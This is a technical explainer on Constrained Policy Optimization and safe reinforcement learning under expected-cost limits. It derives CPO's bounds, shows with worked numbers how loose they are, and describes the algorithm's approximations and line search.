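# Constrained Policy Optimization and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Limits on Expected Cost

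## What it means to limit a cost on average

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many tasks also have outcomes the agent should limit, such as collisions, wear on a motor or harmful sentences. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to train agents under such requirements. A common approach counts the unwanted outcomes as a cost, separate from the reward, and requires the average cost to stay under a chosen limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented the first general-purpose algorithm that trains neural networks under such limits with guarantees at every update. Many later methods build on this algorithm, which is also called Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), or compete with it. Because outcomes are partly random, the cost of a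 single run can exceed the limit even when the average does not, and this restricts how much protection these methods can offer.

Training runs in a loop. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number r, the reward. For a delivery robot the state might hold its position and speed, the actions might be motor commands, and the reward might be progress towards the door. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. One pass from a starting state to the end is a run; the literature also uses "episode", "trajectory" and "rollout". The standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

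J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The E stands for the average over all the runs the policy could produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the subject, justifies discounting intuitively, because cash now is better than cash later, and mathematically, because an undiscounted sum over infinitely many steps may not converge to a finite number. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value.

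The algorithms use three more quantities. The value V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onward if the agent follows its policy. The action-value Q(s,a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage is the difference between them, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). If a robot's expected total at a junction is 10, but 12 if it first turns left, then turning left has an advantage of 2. Advantages are defined the same way for costs, where a positive advantage means that the action has a higher expected cost than the policy's average in that state.

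### The constrained Markov decision process

States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states together make up a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost C for each step and a limit d. Achiam and colleagues define the expected cost exactly as they define the expected reward, with C in place of r:

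J_C(π) = E[ C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ]

The problem is then to maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, and a feasible policy must meet every limit. A feasible policy may not exist. For example, if every route to the door costs at least 30, no policy meets a limit of 25.

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) framework is older than deep learning. The usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Altman had already worked out much of the theory for total expected costs, with discounted costs as a special case, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998). The motivating problems came from queues and networks. Routledge, the book's publisher, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and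 losses low and throughput high. When there are few states and their transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds the best feasible policy. CPO and related methods are for problems with many states and unknown transition probabilities. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, which introduced the Safety Gym test suite, calls the CMDP the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies are allowed.

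An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but in a CMDP the best policy may have to randomize, as Csaba Szepesvári explains in the essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Suppose a robot can take a short route that costs 40 or a long one that costs 10. It earns more on the short route, and its expected cost is limited to 25. Its best policy is to choose each route with probability 1/2, which gives an expected cost of exactly 25, even though half of its runs cost 40. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that with n limits, some optimal policy randomizes in at most n states.

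### What the average covers

The coin makes the policy's actions random. The environment adds more randomness, since the starting state may vary and the same action in the same state may lead to different places. OpenAI's introduction gives the probability of a run as the probability of the starting state multiplied, for every step, by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. The expected cost is the average cost over all possible runs, weighted by these probabilities.

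Error from finite samples is separate from the definition of J_C(π), which is a fixed number for a given policy. In most applications the transition probabilities are unknown, so an algorithm has to estimate J_C(π) from a batch of runs. A feasible policy can therefore look infeasible, or the reverse. A theorem about J_C(π) applies to the agent's true average cost and does not establish how accurate the estimate is.

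### What a limit of 25 permits

Take a limit of 25 on the total cost of a run. All four of these policies are feasible:

| Policy | Expected cost | Runs that cost more than 25 | Costliest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always costs 25 | 25 | none | 25 |
| Costs 10 or 40, with equal chance | 25 | 50% | 40 |
| Costs 26 in 96% of runs, otherwise 0 | 24.96 | 96% | 26 |
| Costs 0 in 99% of runs, 2,500 in 1% | 25 | 1% | 2,500 |

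In a CMDP, these policies are equally acceptable, and the best one is whichever earns the most reward. If the last policy earns slightly more than the first, it is the optimal solution, even if a cost of 2,500 means a wrecked robot. Whether that is a defect depends on what the cost represents. For wear on a gearbox or a monthly energy bill, costs add up across runs, so the average is what matters. The average is the wrong quantity for an example in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which an electric car must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. If the car alternates between trips that need half its charge and trips that need one and a half times its charge, it meets the limit on average but strands its driver on every second trip.

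The average still restricts single runs to some degree. Suppose costs are never negative and a share p of runs cost at least some amount a. The other runs cost at least 0, so the average is at least p × a. If the average is at most d, then p is at most d/a. This is Markov's inequality:

P(cost of a run ≥ a) ≤ d/a

With d = 25, at most 10% of runs can reach a cost of 250 and at most 1% can reach 2,500. The last policy in the table exactly meets that bound, so the average alone cannot give a stronger one. For a = 25 the bound is 100%, which is no restriction, and the third policy comes close to it while remaining feasible. The bound also requires that costs are never negative. CPO's definition allows a cost to be any real number, and if costs can be negative, a few runs with very negative costs can offset a disaster of any size.

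Rare large costs also make the average hard to measure. In a batch of 100 runs, the last policy has a 37% chance of producing no costly run, which gives an estimated cost of 0. It has a 26% chance of producing two or more, which gives an estimate of at least 50, twice the limit. The standard error of the estimate is about 25, as large as the limit itself, and reducing it to 2.5 takes 9,900 runs. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the number of runs that guarantees a given accuracy for any distribution of costs. This number grows with the square of the ratio of the largest possible cost to the tolerated error. For an error of 2.5 and a 5% risk of failure per update, it is more than eight million here. They acknowledge that their own robot experiments do not satisfy the formula, though they measured better safety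 than the theory guarantees. Practical algorithms also often use biased estimates, and the paper's bound includes a term for this bias that remains however large the batch is.

### When the cost is failure itself

The objection to averages mostly disappears when a run costs 1 if it ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Its expected cost is then 1 × P(failure) + 0 × P(no failure), which is the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki build this into the decision process in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011). An agent that enters an error state incurs a cost of 1 as it moves to a final state it cannot leave, so no run can incur the cost twice. Limiting this expected cost to 0.01 therefore limits the share of runs that fail to 1%.

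Benchmarks more often assign a cost of 1 to every unsafe step, so the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of a run containing any unsafe step is at most this expected number. The expected number can be much larger than the probability. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe state in 1% of runs, and spends 50 steps there each time, has a failure probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.5. Limiting the expected count to 0.01 would guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, but it would also rule out this policy, which already meets that target. A limit of 25 gives no useful bound on the failure probability through this inequality, because a probability can never exceed 1.

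Mestres and colleagues found that assigning a cost only once per failed run tended to stall learning in their humanoid and drone tasks, possibly because the signal is so sparse. They went back to a cost on every step, with a limit strict enough to imply the failure probability they wanted. Wachi and colleagues also list formulations that require the total cost of a run to stay under its limit with probability 1, which they expect to be safer but to earn less reward. Tail constraints, which limit how often or how badly the worst runs go wrong, fall between these formulations and limits on the average.

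### Three ways to add up a cost

The limit d is meaningful only once we specify how to sum the cost, and the literature does this in at least three ways. CPO's theory uses the discounted total. Ray and colleagues use the undiscounted total over an episode of fixed length, with a cost of 1 for each step that contains an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. They also report the cost rate, which is the total cost over a training run divided by the number of steps in that run.

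Suppose an agent has an unsafe contact on one step in 40, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Its cost rate is 0.025, its episode total is 25, and its discounted total, with γ = 0.99, is 2.5. If a designer sets a limit of 25 for the episode total but the algorithm applies it to the discounted total, the agent can have an unsafe contact on one step in four without exceeding the limit. This mistake is easy to make because, according to OpenAI's introduction, people often set out to optimize the undiscounted total but use discount factors when they estimate values.

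Discounting also gives less weight to harm that occurs late in a run. Paternain and colleagues, in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), point out that a discounted total is equivalent to a plain total over a run of random length. With γ = 0.99, each step in effect has a 1% chance of being the last, so a typical run lasts about 100 steps and what happens at step 500 hardly matters. In the scheme of Mestres and colleagues, a limit on the undiscounted cost keeps the probability of failure below a target δ. By their formula, discounting over the 500 steps of their humanoid episodes raises this bound to about 1.3δ when γ = 0.999 and about 30δ when γ = 0.99.

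The cost rate is an average over all of training, including the early stages when the agent has learned little. Ray and colleagues prefer it as a measure of harm done during training because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. They concede that a steady run can have the same rate as one that swings between very safe and very unsafe, and that in a long run, safer behavior later can offset a bad start.

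### A fixed penalty or a multiplier

The older way to discourage a cost is a fixed penalty. The designer picks a weight λ before training, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at each step, and runs any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. If reward and cost share a discount factor, the algorithm then maximizes J(π) − λJ_C(π). With λ = 0.5, an extra unit of cost improves this objective whenever it brings more than half a unit of reward. The designer sets no limit on expected cost, and learns what expected cost a given λ leads to only by training with it. Ray and colleagues make this their main objection, and add that too small a weight produces unsafe behaviour while too large a one can keep the agent from learning anything. Also, when the best feasible policy has to randomize, no fixed weight makes it the unique optimum.

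The alternative is to fix the limit and let the algorithm find the weight, which is then called a multiplier. The starting point is the Lagrangian, a formula that merges the reward and the limit:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes L when λ takes whatever value makes L smallest. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and a growing λ pushes L down without bound. If the policy is feasible, the smallest value of L is J(π), at λ = 0. Maximizing L against the worst λ is therefore the same problem as maximizing reward under the limit. Lagrangian methods approximate this in small steps. They raise λ in proportion to the excess when the measured cost is above d, lower it when the cost is below d, and improve the policy in between. CPO also weights the cost, but computes the weight afresh at every update.

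Errors in measuring cost also affect the multiplier, λ, because it is adjusted according to measured cost. For the policy that costs 2,500 in 1% of runs, more than a third of batches of 100 runs would contain no costly runs, and λ would fall as if the agent had been perfectly safe. Even with perfect measurement, both the fixed penalty and the Lagrangian include cost only as the average J_C(π), so at equal reward they score this policy the same as the one that always costs 25.

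## Constrained Policy Optimization: the theorem and what it guarantees

An agent that learns by repeated updates has data only from its current policy, but the cost limit applies to the next one. CPO predicts a candidate policy's expected cost from the current policy's runs, because trying out every candidate to measure its cost would be slow and, on a real robot, could cause the damage the limit is meant to prevent. The theorem behind CPO bounds the error of this prediction.

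### Predicting one policy's cost from another's runs

Let π be the current policy, π′ a candidate, and A_C(s,a) the cost advantage of an action under π. The derivation starts from an exact identity:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) × E[ A_C(s,a) ], with s from ρ_π′ and a from π′

Here ρ_π′ is the share of time that π′ spends in each state, with later steps discounted by γ. The factor 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, turns a per-step average into a discounted total.

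The identity holds because the value terms cancel. An action's advantage is, on average, its immediate cost plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Summing these terms with discounting along a run of π′ cancels every value except that of the starting state. This leaves the run's total discounted cost minus the expected total under π from the same start. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses the same identity for rewards and credits it to Kakade and Langford (2002).

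Unfortunately, the identity needs the states that π′ would visit, and nobody has run π′ yet. So CPO swaps ρ_π′ for ρ_π, the distribution it has samples from. The result is the surrogate:

J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × E[ A_C(s,a) ], with s from ρ_π and a from π′

The actions still follow π′, but the algorithm needs no new runs because it can weight each recorded action by π′(a|s)/π(a|s), the factor by which the candidate policy makes that action more or less likely.

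A small example shows the error the swap introduces. A robot at a junction turns onto a ledge with probability 0.1. On the ledge it takes a careless step, at a cost of 1, also with probability 0.1. Without discounting, its expected cost is 0.01. A candidate policy raises both probabilities to 0.2, so its true expected cost is 0.04. The surrogate starts from the old cost of 0.01. It adds 0.01 for the extra visits to the ledge, at the old rate of careless steps, and 0.01 for the extra careless steps, at the old rate of visits, which gives 0.03. The missing 0.01 is the product of the two changes, 0.1 × 0.1. If both probabilities had risen only to 0.15, the surrogate would have missed 0.0025, a quarter as much for half the change. In general, the surrogate and the true cost have the same value and gradient at the current policy, so for small steps the error shrinks faster than the step.

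### Bounding the error

The surrogate and the identity average the same quantity, the candidate's expected cost advantage in a state, over two different distributions of states. Two such averages can differ only as far as the quantity is large and the distributions disagree. For the size of the quantity, Achiam and colleagues take its largest absolute value in any state:

ε = max over s of | E[ A_C(s,a) ] |, with a from π′

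For the disagreement they use the total variation distance, D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. At the robot's junction the two policies are 0.1 apart. The error of the surrogate is then at most

2ε/(1−γ) × D_TV(ρ_π′, ρ_π)

This expression still contains ρ_π′. The new step in the proof bounds the distance between the state distributions by the average distance between the policies, over states that the current policy visits:

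D_TV(ρ_π′, ρ_π) ≤ γ/(1−γ) × E[ D_TV(π′, π)[s] ], with s from ρ_π

At each step, the two policies need to act differently in only a small share of runs. But a run that has gone a different way may never come back, so the bound has to count the difference for the rest of the run, and with discounting the rest of a run is worth about 1/(1−γ) steps. Putting the pieces together gives Corollary 2 of the CPO paper:

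J_C(π′) ≤ surrogate + 2γε/(1−γ)² × E[ D_TV(π′, π)[s] ]

One factor of 1/(1−γ) converts a cost per step into a total, and the other arises because trajectories under the two policies can diverge and stay different. A corresponding lower bound holds for reward, since the risk there is that the true value is lower than predicted.

Earlier bounds depended on the largest difference between the two policies in any state. The bound in Schulman and colleagues grows with the square of that difference. It can't be evaluated when there are too many states to list, and constraining every state separately was impractical, so their practical algorithm, TRPO, limited the average divergence instead. They called this a heuristic and reported that it worked about as well in experiments as limiting the maximum. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, then proved a bound that uses the average, which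 can be estimated from runs of the current policy. CPO's theorem extends that result to costs.

The bound can be very loose. In the junction example with γ = 0.99, the surrogate is off by about 0.01, while Corollary 2 allows an error of 2.2, even though no run there can have a total cost above 1. The formula allows for differences that persist for a hundred steps, but these runs end after two. Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight only in the sense that both sides are zero when the two policies are identical.

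The last step replaces total variation with KL divergence, which trust-region algorithms already used. The KL divergence in a given state is the average of log(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)) over the new policy's actions. By Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2) for any two distributions. Since the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, the average total variation is at most √(D̄_KL/2), where D̄_KL is the KL divergence averaged over the states that π visits. At the junction, the KL divergence is 0.044, so the upper bound on total variation is 0.15, while the true value is 0.1.

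### The update that would keep the limit

An algorithm could now add the worst-case error to the predicted cost and accept only candidates whose sum stays under d. Achiam and colleagues write down this update first. It maximizes

E[ A(s,a) ] − α√D̄_KL

over candidate policies, subject to

J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × E[ A_C(s,a) ] + β√D̄_KL ≤ d

with α and β large enough to cover the error in reward and in cost. If the first policy is feasible, every later one is too, and the expected reward never falls. The update always has a solution, since the current policy satisfies the constraint with D̄_KL = 0.

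The coefficients are so large that they allow only tiny policy updates. Corollary 2 and Pinsker's inequality give β = √2·γε/(1−γ)², which is about 1,400 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. If the current policy is one unit below its cost limit and the candidate's surrogate cost is no higher, D̄_KL must stay below (1/1,400)², or about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Schulman and colleagues had found the same problem with their penalty for reward, which permits only "very small" steps.

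They can even be zero. The true ε depends on the candidate policy, so a fixed coefficient must use a value that covers every candidate. In the 2016 paper, Achiam uses the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state and warns that a worst-case value may make the step too conservative. In fact, this value rules out any step when γ exceeds 1/2, as it usually does. Moving the policy by one unit of average total variation can raise the surrogate reward per step by at most twice the largest absolute advantage, while the penalty is γ/(1−γ) times that maximum. For γ = 0.99, the penalty is at least 99 times the gain, so the best guaranteed update is to leave the policy unchanged.

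### The trust-region update and its two guarantees

CPO drops both penalties and limits the size of the step directly. From the current policy π_k it chooses the next policy by solving:

maximize E[ A(s,a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1−γ) × E[ A_C(s,a) ] ≤ d

and D̄_KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

States come from π_k's distribution and actions from the candidate. The first constraint puts the surrogate cost under the limit with no margin for error. The second defines the trust region, and the designer picks its size δ. Larger steps become possible, but the worst-case error no longer counts against the limit and shows up in the guarantee instead. This is Proposition 2:

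J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)²

The proof uses Corollary 2, which bounds the new policy's expected cost from above by its surrogate cost plus 2γε/(1−γ)² times the average total variation. The first constraint keeps the surrogate cost at or below d, and the second keeps the average total variation at or below √(δ/2).

Proposition 1 is the counterpart for reward, and Achiam and colleagues prove it for trust-region methods in general:

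J(π_{k+1}) − J(π_k) ≥ −√(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)²

with ε now computed from reward advantages. Its proof uses the fact that the current policy is itself a candidate, with a surrogate gain of zero, so the best candidate cannot have a negative one. They state that CPO inherits this guarantee. That holds when π_k meets the limit. If π_k is over the limit, staying put violates the cost constraint, the update may have to sacrifice reward to get back under, and the floor in Proposition 1 no longer applies.

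Proposition 1 bounds how much return each update can lose relative to the previous policy, so over a hundred updates the losses could in principle add up to a hundred times that bound. Proposition 2 bounds how far expected cost can exceed the limit d after any update. This bound is the same after a hundred updates as after one, because each update's constraint starts from the current policy's expected cost. If one update overshoots d by 3, the next has to make up that 3. The bound also holds for a training run that starts above d, as long as each update has a solution.

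The theorem does not guarantee that condition. The penalized update keeps every policy feasible, so the next problem is solvable, but Proposition 2 allows the trust-region update to exceed the cost limit. If ε is at most 0.1 for every candidate in the trust region, one update can lower the surrogate cost by at most 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the current policy is more than 10 over the limit, the update then has no solution and Proposition 2 does not apply. The CPO implementation instead takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost.

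### What the bound comes to in numbers

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the proposition's bound on expected cost exceeds d by 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140, where 0.141 is the square root of 2δ. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so a bound of d + 140 rules out no policy. Reducing the excess to 1 with the same ε would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, some 20,000 times smaller.

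The discount factor does most of this. The table keeps ε at 0.1 and, for the excess, δ at 0.01:

| γ | Largest possible total cost | Excess in Proposition 2 | δ needed for an excess of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.3 | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5.4 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 140 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.995 | 200 | 563 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 14,100 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

When γ is above about 0.986, the excess is larger than any cost the agent could incur. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. At those settings the excess is about 5,600 times ε, so ε would have to be below 0.002 for the theorem to keep the expected cost within even twice their highest limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), whose algorithm in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* extends CPO, point out that their bounds and CPO's both loosen as γ approaches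 1 unless δ shrinks to match.

The proof bounds the distance between the two state distributions by γ/(1−γ) × √(δ/2), which is 7 in the example. A total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the bound can be tightened by replacing this value with 1, which caps the excess at 2ε/(1−γ), or 20. The capped bound excludes some outcomes, but it is still weak. A limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 corresponds to a discounted limit of 2.5 when the unsafe steps are evenly spread. The capped bound is then 22.5, which would allow more than one step in five to be unsafe.

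Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have encountered the same growth, because a response can be thousands of steps long. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate bounds on the surrogate's error for a response of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time), with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token and a reward of at most 1. The classical bound is 1,677. Capping the distances at 1 reduces it to 114. The best of their own bounds is 8.2, or 4.1 if the total variation distances are also known. All of these exceed the maximum reward. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the cap to a bound based on average divergence and gets an error bound that grows with the length of the response instead of its square.

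The overshoots of 20 and 140 are worst cases over every environment with the same γ and ε, so CPO need not overshoot by that much in practice. In the junction example, the actual error is far below the worst case. But if CPO does keep close to its limit at ordinary settings, Proposition 2 does not explain why.

### Why ε is hard to control

Treating ε as a constant makes the theorem's bound look somewhat looser than it is. The current policy's average advantage is zero in every state by definition, so ε is zero when the policy does not change and usually grows with the size of the step. If the largest absolute advantage in a state is M, the candidate's expected advantage there is at most 2M times the distance between the two policies in that state. Li and colleagues prove a version of this bound for rewards between 0 and 1.

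Suppose the KL divergence were at most δ in every state. With δ = 0.01, the policies would be at most 0.071 apart in any state, and with M = 0.7 that gives an ε of 0.1, the value in the example. A smaller δ would now shrink both √(2δ) and ε, so the excess would fall in proportion to δ. An excess of 1 would need a δ of about 7 × 10⁻⁵, which is still 140 times smaller than the usual setting, but much closer to it than the earlier factor of 20,000.

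However, CPO limits only the average KL divergence over states, so the policy can still change drastically in a rare state. Li and colleagues prove by example that no function of the average can bound the maximum. If the KL divergence is 1 in a state that occurs with probability p and 0 everywhere else, the average is p, but the maximum is 1 however small p becomes.

Even with δ = 0.01, the policy can change a great deal in rarely visited states. Suppose that in some state the current policy takes a dangerous action 5% of the time and the candidate always takes it. The KL divergence there is log 20, about 3, so the candidate can still be inside the trust region if the current policy spends less than one step in 300 in that state. The candidate's ε is then at least 95% of the gap in expected cost between the dangerous action and the alternatives, and that gap can be nearly 100 if the action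 leads to a lasting failure. An agent rarely visits states it has learned to avoid, so the average KL divergence gives little weight to the states where a change of behaviour could increase expected cost the most.

The algorithm also cannot check ε directly, because ε is a maximum over all states, including ones missing from the data, and depends on the new policy. Achiam's 2016 paper suggests setting it either to a worst-case value, which stalls learning, or to a reasonable guess, which may let performance get worse.

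### What the proof assumes

The propositions assume that the update has a solution and that the algorithm finds it exactly, but the proofs require less. Proposition 2 requires only that the new policy satisfy both constraints, whether or not it earns the most reward, and Proposition 1 requires that the surrogate gain not be negative. Even these weaker conditions are hard to ensure for a neural network, so the implementation solves a simplified problem and then uses a line search to shorten the step until the constraints hold on the sampled data.

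A stronger assumption is that every average is exact. The constraint uses the current policy's true expected cost, cost advantages and state distribution, but an algorithm has only estimates of these. Tangri and Calliess note that neither the CPO paper's bounds nor their own account for the resulting estimation error.

Part of the gap can be bounded. The 2016 paper includes a version of the reward bound for estimated advantages, and the same argument works for costs. If the estimates are off by at most c, the bound grows by 2c/(1−γ) times the average total variation. In the running example, an error of 0.1 adds at most 1.4 and an error of 1 adds at most 14. But this covers only errors in the advantages and assumes all other averages are exact. An error in J_C(π_k) shifts the estimated cost of every candidate by the same amount, so if a batch of runs underestimates the current policy's cost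 by 5, the update may allow a cost 5 higher than it should. If a batch misses a policy's rare high-cost runs, so that an expected cost of 25 is estimated as 0, the update can accept candidates whose cost is 25 above the limit, even with no error in the surrogate.

The theorem also depends on discounting, since the bound has no finite value at γ = 1. Many safety requirements concern long-run averages, such as unsafe contacts per hour of operation. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, derive a bound for that case, replacing 1/(1−γ) with a constant that reflects how slowly the effect of the starting state fades under the slowest-mixing policy. If every policy mixes quickly, the constant stays moderate over any length of time. Their bound assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy, which is false in a task where a robot can damage itself beyond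 repair.

### What the theorem leaves out

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem bounds only the expected cost. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality uses that bound to limit the share of runs that reach a given cost. The share is at most the bound on expected cost divided by the given cost. Because the theorem allows expected cost to exceed the limit, the excess must be added to the limit before dividing, which weakens the result. With a discounted limit of 2.5 and the capped excess of 20, up to 45% of runs could have a discounted cost of 50 or more, compared with up to 5% if there were no excess.

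The theorem also does not guarantee that training stays under the limit. The CPO paper describes this guarantee inconsistently. Its abstract claims "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which matches Proposition 2, but its review of earlier work says that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", which is true only of the penalized update that the algorithm does not use. A designer could set the limit at d minus the excess, but with a discounted limit of 2.5 and an excess of 20, the new limit would be -17.5, which no policy can meet if costs are never negative. Eight years after CPO, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) still describes the satisfaction of safety constraints during learning as largely unresolved.

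Proposition 1 limits how much reward one update can lose. It does not show that reward rises over time, that the policies converge, or that they approach the best feasible policy. The penalized update rules out losses of reward, but its policies can still stop improving well short of the best one. Because each update searches only near the current policy, training may not reach a better policy that lies beyond a stretch of worse ones.

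Finally, the theorem applies only to the cost function the designer wrote down. If that function assigns no cost to some kind of harm, a policy can cause that harm without limit and remain feasible. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) addresses the objection that constraints just move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Achiam replies that people can train cost functions from human judgments, as they do reward functions, and that a cost may carry over between tasks better than a reward does, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building. He offers this as a conjecture. He also concedes that even the best constrained algorithm will not make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless someone has first assembled correct medical data and ways to test the answers.

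## Constrained Policy Optimization as it is run: approximations and first experiments

To apply CPO's update to a neural network with thousands of parameters, Achiam and colleagues solve a simplified version of it, test the result on the sampled data, and shorten the step if the test fails. They use a separate rule for policies that are too far over the limit, and a stricter cost to leave room for the remaining errors.

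### Simplifying the update

Let x be the change in the network's parameters. For small changes the surrogates for reward and cost are close to straight lines, so CPO describes each by its gradient at the current policy. The reward gradient g lists how fast the surrogate reward rises with each parameter, and gᵀx, the sum of the products of matching entries, is the predicted gain. The cost gradient b does the same for cost. KL divergence needs a curved approximation, because both it and its gradient are zero at the current policy. CPO uses ½xᵀHx, where the Fisher information matrix H records how sharply the divergence rises in each direction. The update becomes:

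maximize gᵀx

subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here c = J_C(π_k) − d is the current policy's excess over the limit, which is negative when there is slack.

This problem has one unknown per parameter, or about 9,000 for the largest network in the 2017 experiments. Its dual problem has one unknown per constraint. Put a weight λ on the cost constraint and a weight μ on the trust region, and the best step for any given weights is

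x = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − λb)

Substituting this step back leaves a problem in the weights alone:

minimize (q − 2λr + λ²s)/(2μ) − λc + μδ, over λ ≥ 0 and μ > 0

with q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. The weight λ is the multiplier on cost, as in a Lagrangian method, and μ sets the length of the step. (The CPO paper writes ν and λ for these two.) Each further cost limit adds one multiplier. With a single limit the solution is a formula. If the limit restricts the step, then

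μ = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) and λ = (r + μc)/s

and otherwise λ = 0 and μ = √(q/2δ). CPO computes both weights from scratch at every update.

The trust region in the CPO paper includes a factor of ½ that the paper's dual and closed-form solution leave out. Using those formulas as printed halves the KL divergence a step may use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wen, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the dual with the matching term, and the CPO code in OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, correctly uses 2δ.

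The remaining obstacle is computing H⁻¹. For 9,000 parameters, H has about 81 million entries, and inverting it at every update would take too long. But the formulas need only H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, which the conjugate gradient method approximates by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. A program can do this without storing H, but it still takes more computation than an ordinary gradient step. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) lists this extra computation as a drawback of the whole family of methods.

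### A step in two dimensions

In an example with two policy parameters and H equal to the identity matrix, the trust region is a disc. With δ = 0.02, its radius is √0.04 = 0.2. The reward gradient is (1, 1), the cost gradient is (0, 1), and the slack is 0.05.

Without a cost limit, the best step is (0.141, 0.141), which has the full length of 0.2 and follows the reward gradient. It raises the predicted cost by 0.141, 0.091 more than the slack. CPO holds the second coordinate at 0.05 and makes the first as large as the radius allows, √(0.04 − 0.0025) = 0.194. Its step is therefore (0.194, 0.05), with μ = 5.16 and λ = 0.74. The predicted gain in reward is 0.244, compared with 0.283 for the unconstrained step.

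The same gradients give very different multipliers depending on where the current policy stands:

| Current cost | Step | Multiplier λ | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 below the limit | (0.141, 0.141) | 0 | +0.283 |
| 0.05 below | (0.194, 0.05) | 0.74 | +0.244 |
| At the limit | (0.2, 0) | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.1 above | (0.173, −0.1) | 1.58 | +0.073 |
| 0.19 above | (0.062, −0.19) | 4.04 | −0.128 |
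| 0.3 above | (0, −0.2), a recovery step | none | −0.2 |

A real update with one cost limit has the same geometry, however large the network. Lim and Yoo (2026) prove in *LOCU* that an optimal step can always be written as a linear combination of H⁻¹g and the corresponding vector for each cost. With one cost, the search can therefore be restricted to a plane, where a change of coordinates turns the trust region into a disc.

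### Checking the step on the data

The linear and quadratic approximations are accurate only near the current policy, so a step that satisfies the approximate constraints may violate the original ones. CPO therefore uses a backtracking line search. It computes the proposed policy's surrogate cost and KL divergence on the batch without these approximations, and if either is too high, it shortens the step and tries again.

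Suppose the surrogate cost in the example actually changes by x₂ + ½x₁². The proposed step (0.194, 0.05) then adds 0.069, more than the slack of 0.05. At 0.8 times the length it adds 0.052, which is slightly too much. At 0.64 times the length it adds 0.040 and passes, with a predicted gain in reward of 0.156. OmniSafe also multiplies the length by 0.8 after each failure and tries up to 20 lengths, the last about 1.4% of the original. If none passes, the policy stays the same.

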